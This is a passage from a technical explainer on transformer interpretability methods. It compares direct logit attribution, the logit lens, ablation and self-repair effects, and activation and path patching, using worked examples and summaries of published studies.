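where |r| is the length of r. Its dot products with the two components are 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384.

| Method | Score of (3, 0) | Score of (0, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6, the logit |
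| Removal (direct effect) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times component | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |

The gradient scores sum to zero for any stream. Their sum is the dot product of the gradient with r, and the gradient is orthogonal to r because lengthening r slightly without changing its direction leaves the normalised vector unchanged. Removal effects have no fixed sum, and in this example they sum to neither zero nor the logit, because each removal starts from the full stream and changes the scale by a different amount.

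The three methods measure different quantities. DLA divides up the logit that the model actually produced, at the scale it used. Removal measures how the logit would change if one component were missing from the final stream. The gradient gives the effect of a small change. For example, making the second component 1 per cent larger would lower the logit by about 0.0038. None of the three includes a component's influence on later components. A component's DLA also doesn't show whether a later component cancelled what it wrote, a separate problem called erasure.

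### Neurons that act through the scale

Language models contain neurons that work much like the second component in the example. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons in 2024 because they change the entropy of the model's predictions while barely altering the order of the candidates. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so high entropy means low confidence. These neurons are also called confidence neurons.

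*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how such neurons operate. The work began with a few neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small that had unusually large output vectors but affected all logits almost equally. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably did something useful, but their DLA did not show what.

Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional stream that the unembedding maps to logits close to zero for all 50,257 tokens. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions, so the product w · c is close to zero for any token direction w, and so is the neuron's DLA. But the neuron's output still lengthens the stream, which increases the scale and shrinks every logit difference by the same factor. If the logit for "are" is 4 higher than the logit for "is", the odds in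 favour of "are" are about 55 to 1. Increasing the scale by a quarter cuts the difference to 3.2 and the odds to about 25 to 1, but "are" remains the first choice. Since DLA is close to zero, nearly all of the neuron's direct effect is error.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activity and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text, first with the final scale recomputed and then with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons and in some cases removed most of the effect. They call the effect with the scale frozen the "direct effect", whereas here the term means the effect with the scale recomputed. They found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

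Baroni and colleagues tested the same mechanism by fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium until it could run with a fixed number in place of each normalisation scale. Setting the three strongest confidence neurons to their average activity increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the fixed-scale model's. Fine-tuning alone explains part of this difference, since the neurons' effect also shrank, without disappearing, in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

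These neurons appear to hedge the model's predictions. One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents a much larger loss when it is confidently wrong. It is especially active when the text repeats an earlier passage. When Stolfo and colleagues held its activity down to an average level during such repetitions, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. Its activity depends on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Redirecting one such head's attention to the first token lowered the neuron's activity substantially, and redirecting three brought it close to its level on unrepeated text. DLA would show the induction heads raising the repeated token's score but not the neuron moderating the resulting confidence.

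The same mechanism may not be limited to single neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines directions in the residual stream found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a model's activity into simpler parts. Among the directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, some change the model's entropy far more than random ones do, apparently through RMSNorm, while removing others has almost no effect. Lying along such a direction is therefore not enough to show that a component regulates confidence.

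DLA can detect some regulation of confidence. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons affect the logits directly, so DLA on single logits detects them. But a logit difference between two equally common tokens would hide them, because the two changes cancel.

### The logit lens

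DLA scores the terms of the final sum one at a time. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, instead takes the sum as it stands after some earlier layer and decodes it as if it were finished. If rₗ is the stream after layer l, the reading is

lens(l) = w · rₗ / s(rₗ)

The DLA scores of the embedding and all components through layer l add up to w · rₗ / s(r). The logit lens differs only in dividing by the partial stream's own scale, s(rₗ), instead of the final scale, s(r). At any given layer the two therefore rank the tokens in the same order (again ignoring the constants), but they can differ in how strongly they favour the first.

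The change from one lens reading to the next is the effect measured by removing the later layer's output from the partial stream at that point. In the worked example, if the (3, 0) component writes first, the lens reading is 1 after it and 0.6 after the (0, 4) component. This drop of 0.4 matches the direct effect of the second component, whose DLA was 0.

He, Shen and colleagues applied the lens to the 34-layer model Ministral-3-8B on the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Paris". At "of", the top token is "city" from layer 19 to layer 24, then "Paris" through layer 31. At layer 32 it is a run of underscores, and in the last two layers it is "Paris" again. Readings from early layers are mostly unrelated words such as "sorts" and "Nobody". The lens shows only what the unembedding can already decode, so the early layers may still have computed relevant information in a form that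 later layers have to process.

One remedy is to fit a map that converts each layer's states into a form suited to the unembedding, but the result then depends partly on the text used for fitting. He, Shen and colleagues fitted such lenses separately on English and Chinese text and applied both to the same states. Given a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens produced "London" and the Chinese lens produced the Chinese word for London. In Ministral, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of one language differed for only 1 to 10 per cent. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it uses only the model's own weights.

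### Attribution through normalisation and softmax

DLA stops at the logits and freezes the final scale. Two methods from 2026 try to include the nonlinear steps in the attribution itself.

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, aims to divide a token's probability among layers. DLA can't do this, because softmax turns a sum of logit contributions into something that is no longer a sum. Nguyen starts from integrated gradients, a technique that follows a straight line between two points and adds up the effect that the gradient predicts for each small step. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total equals the difference between the function's values at the two ends. Here the function is the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax together, and the path runs from an average stream vector through the stream at each chosen layer to the final stream. Each layer's share is

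share of layer l = probability decoded at layer l − probability decoded at the previous chosen layer

The shares sum to the final probability minus the starting one, because every intermediate value cancels. Nguyen's default version reduces to subtracting consecutive logit-lens probabilities, so it doesn't need gradients.

For any list of numbers, the differences between neighbours add up to the last number minus the first, so the exactness of this sum is no evidence that the shares are meaningful. The shares also depend on which layers the analyst includes. In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", and layer 12's share is 0.959 of the probability of "capital". But layer 12 is the first layer in the list, so its share also includes everything before it.

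Nguyen acknowledges a more serious limitation: the method ignores what a layer contributes through later layers. If layer 5 retrieves a fact that layer 15 turns into a word, the method attributes the word to layer 15. Nguyen proposes testing whether removing the layers the method singles out damages the prediction most, but reports no results. So far, IG-Lens shows the depth at which an answer becomes readable, but doesn't establish which layer produced it.

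Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, keep the logit but handle the final normalisation differently. They point out that a calculation like DLA gives a nonzero score to a component that only lengthens the stream, without changing its direction, even though this leaves the logit unchanged. The gradient gives such a component a score of zero, but it describes only small changes, and in their models a typical block moves the stream by 24 per cent of its length and the first block by 97 per cent. They therefore average the gradient along the straight line from the stream before a block to the stream after it. The dot product of this average with the block's output is exactly the change in the logit between the two points, so the scores of successive blocks again add up without error.

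For whole blocks, the averaged gradient gives the same result as subtracting consecutive lens readings, measured in logits. It also lets us divide a block's effect on the logit among the parts of its output. In the worked example, going from (3, 0) to (3, 4) lowers the logit by 0.4, and the averaged gradient's second entry is −0.1. If the block's output (0, 4) consists of (0, 1) from one head and (0, 3) from another, the heads' shares are −0.1 and −0.3. These sum to −0.4 and include the effect of normalisation, whereas DLA would give both heads zero.

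The result still depends on the order of the blocks in the sum. If (0, 4) had come first in the example, adding (3, 0) would have raised the logit from 0 to 0.6, and (0, 4) would not have lowered it at any step. Layer order is a reasonable convention, but the final normalisation acts only on the completed sum, which is the same in either order.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested their method on VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers, by checking whether the parts of a clip with the highest scores mattered most to the prediction. They revealed those parts first in one test, deleted them first in another, and measured the gap between the results. On Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action clips, the averaged gradient scored 0.452, the gradient at the final stream 0.439, and the plain classifier direction, which corresponds to DLA, 0.414. On a second dataset, the order was the same but the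 differences were smaller, and the averaged gradient ranked whole frames no better than the plain direction did.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to language models. VideoMamba moves information between positions through a running state, where a transformer uses attention, and the method's scores for individual pieces of video depend on that design. The treatment of normalisation does carry over mathematically, because VideoMamba, like a transformer, adds block outputs to a stream, normalises the sum and applies a linear map. The experiments don't test whether the method would identify important heads in a language model better than DLA. Like DLA, it leaves out what later blocks do with an earlier block's output, so the scores for individual pieces of video are estimates even though the block totals are exact.

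## Ablation studies: components that erase or compensate for others

A component's DLA can be correct but misleading about what the component does for the model, because later components may read its output and respond to it, for example by writing the negative of that output to the residual stream. To include those responses, researchers ablate the component (replace its output with something else) and run the rest of the model, which measures the total effect. But the ablated model may behave in ways that the intact model doesn't.

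### Erasure needs no nonlinearity

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and no normalisation. An early head writes (2, 0). A later head attends only to its own position, and its matrices multiply the first coordinate by −1 and the second by 0, so it writes (−2, 0). Other components write (0, 3), and the token's direction is w = (1, 1). The DLA scores are 2, −2 and 3, which sum to the logit, 3.

If we remove the early head, the later head reads zero from the first coordinate and writes nothing, so the logit is still 3. The early head therefore has a total effect of 0, even though its DLA is 2 and every step is linear. In the path expansion, two paths start at the early head. The direct path contributes +2, and the path through the later head contributes −2. DLA assigns the −2 to the later head because that head writes it to the residual stream.

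Erasure can also be partial. If the later head cancelled only 70 per cent of what the early head wrote, removing the early head would lower the logit by 0.6 instead of 2.

### An erased head in GELU-4L

Elhage and colleagues guessed in 2021 that some components clear old information out of the stream to make room. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To track how much of a vector b remains in a vector a, they used the projection ratio:

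PR(a, b) = a · b / |b|²

The ratio is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if a contains the negative of b. They measured it on 300 random samples of training text, with b as one component's output and a as the residual stream at each later point.

Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) stood out. The ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote to the residual stream, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 in the attention block of layer 2. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91 per cent of L0H2's output in the median case.

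A negative ratio doesn't prove that the later heads were responding to L0H2, since they might have written the same vectors anyway. Janiak and colleagues therefore subtracted L0H2's output from what the erasing heads' value matrices read, leaving it in place for everything else. This raised the ratio after the block from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on those heads reading what L0H2 had written. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, which suggests that other components also erase L0H2's output.

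They then measured the effect on DLA, using the logit difference between the model's top two tokens at each position in 30 samples. They isolated the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2 and compared its DLA with L0H2's own. The two had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

To show how this could mislead an analyst, Janiak and colleagues chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output, and wrote a prompt that leads naturally to each. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". The others led to "State" after "I went to university at Michigan", to "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist", and to a double underscore at the start of a Python method. DLA gives L0H2 a sizeable score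 on all four. But when they replaced L0H2's input text with unrelated passages, the score hardly changed. The same replacement severely changed the scores of four other heads with high DLA. L0H2's score on the cupboard prompt evidently doesn't come from inferring that the alternative to "top" is "bottom".

The replacement test shows that L0H2's score doesn't depend on the prompt. The head could still have an effect, since a constant push towards "bottom" would pass the same test. The evidence that the net effect is small comes from the erasure measurements, which cover one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking DLA on prompts with different correct answers, since a contribution that doesn't depend on the prompt tends to average out.

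Larger models show signs of cancellation, though it may be of another kind. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Patrawala and colleagues that adjacent layers' additions to the residual stream partly cancel in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between one layer's addition and the next was about −0.2. This looks more like a general shrinkage than erasure aimed at specific content. *Closed Gates Leak* reports that in all ten models with gated MLPs, an MLP damped the previous layer's actual output less than it damped that layer's output at a different token. The damping comes from neurons whose gates are closed, where the activation function is slightly negative instead of zero.

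### What to put in a component's place

Every ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice affects the result. Zero is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, later components may depend on that vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing a head irrelevant to the task could therefore disrupt later ones that matter. In its experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

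Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other input. Both keep the stream closer to its usual states. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that they remove only the information that varies across the reference set. If every prompt in the set has the same form as "The keys to the cabinet", mean ablation can remove the information that the subject is plural but not that a verb comes next. A single resampled value can favour the right answer by accident, so resample ablation needs many samples. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant that harms the model's predictions least, so that the remaining harm reflects the missing information and not a badly chosen replacement.

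### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared DLA with ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts called for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated the DLA for the model's top token, then replaced the layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how far the token's logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the DLA. A larger fall would be expected, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

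In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the top token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers also compensated. They tended to lower the top token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

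The later layers' combined response was most predictable when layer 23 of 32 was ablated. A linear fit to the ablated layer's direct contribution then explained 92 per cent of the variance in the response. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers, though attention contributed more when earlier layers were ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the response made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

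Researchers had already seen backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused them. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout and it still compensates for ablations, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate erasure from self-repair. One component contributes x, which equals u when it works normally, and a later component adds f, so the output is

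y = x + f(x, u)

Suppose one component writes x along a logit's direction, a later component writes f, and their sum is y = x + f. In the intact run x = u, and ablating the first component sets x to 0. Under erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 in both runs. Under self-repair, f is 0 in the intact run and u in the ablated run, so y is u in both. In either case, the first component has a direct logit attribution (DLA) of u and a total effect of 0. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at what the later component writes in the intact run, which is −u under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

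A component can compensate for a missing one without a switch that detects the failure. Suppose a backup component writes nothing when the main component writes u, and writes u when the main component's output is ablated to zero. The linear function f = u − x, where x is the main component's output, gives the same result in both cases.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used general training text instead of factual prompts. Their models included GPT-2 Small and Medium, Llama-7B and several from the Pythia family, with a million tokens of text for most of them. They defined self-repair as

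self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's DLA

Suppose a head has a DLA of 0.5 and its replacement contributes nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. (Rushing and Nanda call the DLA the "direct effect", but they measure it with the scale frozen.)

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model, but removing them usually still did some damage. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's own contribution, in which case removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had a large DLA, but its DLA on a token had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one head grew during fine-tuning on the two-names task.

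### The part played by normalisation

Some of this repair involves no later component. In Pythia-1B, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. These heads still showed self-repair because DLA leaves out the change in the final normalisation scale. If ablating a head lowers that scale, the other components' outputs contribute more to the logits.

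The scale tends to fall because components often write in similar directions, so removing one reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and measured the scale on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's DLA was highest. It fell on 90.66 per cent of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. Even a 2 per cent fall in the scale widens a gap of 10 between two tokens' logits by 0.2.

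Across many layers of several models, repair through the scale amounted to around 30 per cent of a head's DLA on average. This rough figure covers only the top 2 per cent of tokens for each head, and Rushing and Nanda limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because extreme values otherwise swamped the average. They present it as a sign that the effect is real rather than a precise measurement. The figure is a share of the head's DLA, although the paper describes it in one place as a share of the total repair.

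### Neurons and heads that respond

The rest of the repair comes from later heads and MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda examined the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M while ablating a head just before it. On most tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure, since removing the head also removes the erasure it had triggered.

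A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the top neuron alone made up for at least a tenth of one head's DLA in over 40 per cent of cases. But picking out the top neurons after the fact makes the process look simpler than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40 per cent of the layer's neurons changed by small amounts that largely cancelled. The important neurons also differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

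Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may happen because several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Some heads do respond to their own output in this way. When Rushing and Nanda added one GPT-2 Medium head's output back into the stream it read from, the head contributed less. But they had the impression that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token receive no such backup, so the idea can't cover every head.

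### Replications on larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these sources of repair together in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They used ordinary sentences for the two-names task, where the answer is the name that appears only once. Retrieval heads find that name and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads then lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict, so they act as erasers. Gupta and colleagues zeroed the strongest retrieval heads until each model had lost about 0.8 logits of DLA, and divided up what followed:

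fall in logit difference = DLA removed − suppression released − response of other components − effect of normalisation

The last term includes whatever the others leave out, so the fact that the equation balances is not itself a finding. The sizes of the terms are informative, however (all values are in logits):

| Pythia model | DLA removed | Suppression released | Other heads and MLPs | Normalisation | Fall in logit difference |
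|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smallest models did slightly better without the heads. In the three largest, the output logit difference fell by more than half of the lost direct logit attribution (DLA). The repair came from weaker suppression at 410M, and from the response of other heads at 1B and 1.4B. Normalisation made up for 1 to 15 per cent of the lost DLA, well below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. This may be partly because rescaling changes a score in proportion to its size, and a logit difference of about 4 is often smaller than a single token's logit.

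The total change across attention heads can be small even when individual heads respond strongly. In the 12B model, the heads' changes added up to only 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30. Other heads may partly cancel the responses of these 34, but nobody has tested this. Gupta and colleagues also found substantial repair in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence that repair shrinks with model size is less general, since it comes from templated prompts for a single task and from one trained model of each size, with some support from a second family, OPT.

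### A response present before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup components don't switch on when another component fails. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved the core's activity in steps from its value on one statement to its value on the partner, and measured what later neurons and other directions contributed at each step. They fitted the line

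contribution = own + γ × signal

where the signal is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two statements, and −1 when the core has its partner's value. A component with a negative γ works against the core in the intact model, and its resistance weakens as the signal does. An observer who only compares the model before and after an ablation would see this as compensation. It is the same kind of response as f = u − x in the toy model.

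Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings fairly well. The proportion of negative slopes may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions connected to words for truth and falsehood. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked. This is compatible with the larger estimates, because swapping in a partner's value does not necessarily shorten the stream as deletion does.

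*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also found a gradual response, in GPT-2 Small on the names task. As the main heads' outputs shrank in steps of a quarter, the known backup heads wrote steadily longer vectors, which were 15 per cent longer at full removal. The vectors from random heads changed in length by less than 1 per cent. Ablating the backups reduced the logit difference slightly (by 0.047) with the main heads intact, and by 0.104 with the main heads removed. The backups were therefore already helping before the removal and helped more after it, so their response was more than a release of opposition.

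It is less clear what backup heads respond to. Ahmad and colleagues found stronger responses in directions whose read weights aligned with the core's output, which suggests a direct connection. But when Gupta and colleagues kept the retrieval heads' output from reaching the backup heads alone, the backup heads didn't compensate. They apparently respond to wider changes in the stream, at least on that task.

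### What an ablation can establish

An ablation gives the exact effect, on a particular input, of replacing a component's activity with a particular value. Whether this removes the component's information depends on the value. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The neutral value is 2, midway between the two. Setting the activity to 0 pushes it further towards "false" than false statements do. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, the signal for a true statement becomes −2, and the signal for a false statement doubles.

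Ablation can also put the stream in a state that no input would produce and that the model was never trained on. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a function, but came to suspect that some of it was a by-product of such states. They suggest freezing the normalisation scale, changing only the input to selected later components, or avoiding zero ablation. Another precaution is to compare the ablation with a disturbance of the same size that is unrelated to what the component computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) made this comparison in a vision model that combines attention with another architecture. Compensation there depended on the content of the removed block, not on the size of the disturbance, so an unusual state alone doesn't explain it.

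Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still find the components that matter to a task when repair is partial, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stand out anyway. This is less reassuring on narrow tasks where repair is complete. In Pythia-1B, zeroing the retrieval heads raised the logit difference by 0.23, so a search that ranks components by the damage from removing them could discard the heads that supply the answer.

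## Activation patching: experiments on whole activations and paths

An ablation replaces a component's output with a value that usually has no particular meaning for the task. Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a matched prompt, which makes the experiment much more specific. The prompts "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" differ only in "keys" and "key", so patching between them can only reveal where the model handles that difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that represent the fact that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

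### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual form of the experiment, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and store the activations of interest, such as each head's output at each position.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, "The key to the cabinet", and record the logits.
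3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its stored clean value, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual.

The third run is then repeated for every other activation of interest. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. To score a patch, Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is":

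patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. If patching one head raises it from −2 to 1, the effect is 3/6 = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The effect is negative for a component that works against the right answer.

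Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to test whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks without that activation.

In both directions, the result is exact for that intervention, however nonlinear the model is. But it applies only to one activation, one replacement value and one pair of prompts. We make assumptions about linearity when we combine several such results.

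### What the additive stream supplies

Researchers can patch activations in any network, but a residual stream makes the effect of a patch easy to describe. If a component wrote c in the current run and c′ in the stored one, replacing its output changes the stream at that position from r to r + (c′ − c). All later components read the new sum, with a newly computed normalisation scale. *Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) formalises this description by representing every patch as a vector added to the stream at some layer and position.

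We can also replace the whole stream at every position after some layer. The rest of the model then gets the same input as in the other run, so it produces the same logits. This patch always scores 1, so it is a good test of the code but gives no information about the model.

Patching the whole stream at a single position is more informative. Just after the embedding, our two prompts differ only at "keys", so a patch there scores 1 and a patch anywhere else scores 0. After the last layer, only the stream at "cabinet" affects the prediction of the next word, so a patch there scores 1. Repeating the experiment at each layer shows at which layers the information moves from "keys" to "cabinet".

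Because the stream is a sum, we can also give different components different versions of it. In path patching, for example, one head can read r + (c′ − c) while every other component still reads r.

### Path patching as an algorithm

Ordinary patching measures a total effect but doesn't show how it came about. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two arrangements of components A, B and C. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B also reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A and B can give the same results in both cases. Changing only what C reads directly from A distinguishes the two arrangements, because this change has an effect only in the second.

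Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a version that traces the influence of one attention head, the sender, on a chosen receiver. The receiver can be another head's query, key or value, or the final stream. It takes four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the new prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the new prompt and every other head's output held at its original value. Recompute the MLP layers and normalisation, and record what the receiver would get.
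4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender back to normal and the receiver set to the recorded value. Recompute everything after the receiver and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every path that passes through another head but leaves paths through only MLP layers open. The "direct effect" on the logits in Wang and colleagues' work is therefore broader than the direct effect defined earlier, which holds all other outputs fixed. Measuring the narrower effect requires holding the MLP outputs fixed as well.

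Path patching can reveal an effect that ordinary patching misses. In the earlier example of erasure, replacing the first head's output with zero leaves the logit unchanged, because the later head then has nothing to cancel. Sending the same change only to the final stream lowers the logit by 2, and sending it only to the later head raises the logit by 2. These two effects add up to the total effect of zero because every step in the example is linear.

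### Why single patches are not shares

Let M be the quantity we measure, such as the logit difference, and let a and b be two activations that each go from 0 in the corrupted run to 1 in the clean run. Neither reads the other. Three simple formulas for M give very different results:

| | M = a + b | M = ab | M = a + b − ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run, M(0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean run, M(1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
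| Effect of denoising either one | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Effect of noising either one | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When M is a sum, each patch changes M by 1 in either direction. When M is a product, it behaves like a logical AND. Denoising a alone does nothing because b is still 0, but noising a alone reduces M to 0. The formula in the last column behaves like an OR. Either input is enough, so denoising one input restores M and noising one input has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND-like structures arise in transformers when one component depends on another, and OR-like structures when a model has redundant parts such as backup heads.

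The last row is the interaction term:

I = M(1,1) − M(1,0) − M(0,1) + M(0,0)

It measures how far the effect of changing both inputs differs from the sum of the separate effects. Rearranging the definition gives

total change = effect of denoising a + effect of denoising b + I

For the product, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. If we treat the effects of single patches as shares of the credit, the shares sum to 0 under denoising and 2 under noising, but the total effect is 1. Averaging the two directions gives each input a half. These shares sum to 1, but only because averaging splits the interaction equally, and nothing in the model requires an equal split.

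Rearranging again shows that the loss from noising a equals the gain from denoising a plus I. Patching in both directions is therefore an easy way to test for an interaction. If the two effects differ in size, there is an interaction, and the activation has no single effect size for that pair of prompts. Equal sizes are weaker evidence of additivity, because a real model has many other components and the interactions with them could cancel.

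The effects of patches can also fail to add up in a linear model if one activation feeds the other. Suppose a component copies a, and M is the copy. Denoising either a or the copy raises M by 1, and denoising both also raises it by only 1. Each measured effect is exact, but adding them counts the same signal twice. Heimersheim and Nanda give a related example, a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron detects the combination. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the effect of everything before it. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both words.

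Interactions matter less when the changes are small. If a and b both start at 1 and rise by 0.1, their product rises by 0.21, close to the 0.2 total of the separate effects. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez tested this in a GPT-2-style model with a list of capitals that ended in "The capital of Spain is". They added two vectors to the stream at the last position after layer 7, separately and then together. For small vectors, the joint effect mostly stayed within 20 per cent of the sum of the separate effects, measured against their combined size. The gap grew for larger vectors, and swapping in a value from another prompt is often not a small change.

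Zhang and Nanda measured the gap for realistic patches by denoising MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, either one layer at a time or in windows of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers. For these three window sizes, the strongest window had 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed effect of patching its layers one at a time. They suggest that several layers may do together what none can do alone, or that patching a whole window may stop corrupted information from passing through it. The second explanation doesn't require nonlinearity, since later layers in a window depend on the outputs of earlier ones. Under either explanation, the measured effect is that of the whole window rather than of its middle layer.

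### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The best-known use of path patching is Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification (IOI), the two-names task that later work on backup heads also used. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

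For each experiment, Wang and colleagues paired an ordinary prompt with one in which three unrelated names replaced the originals, so that no name occurred twice. They then patched activations from the second prompt into the first (noising), working backwards from the output.

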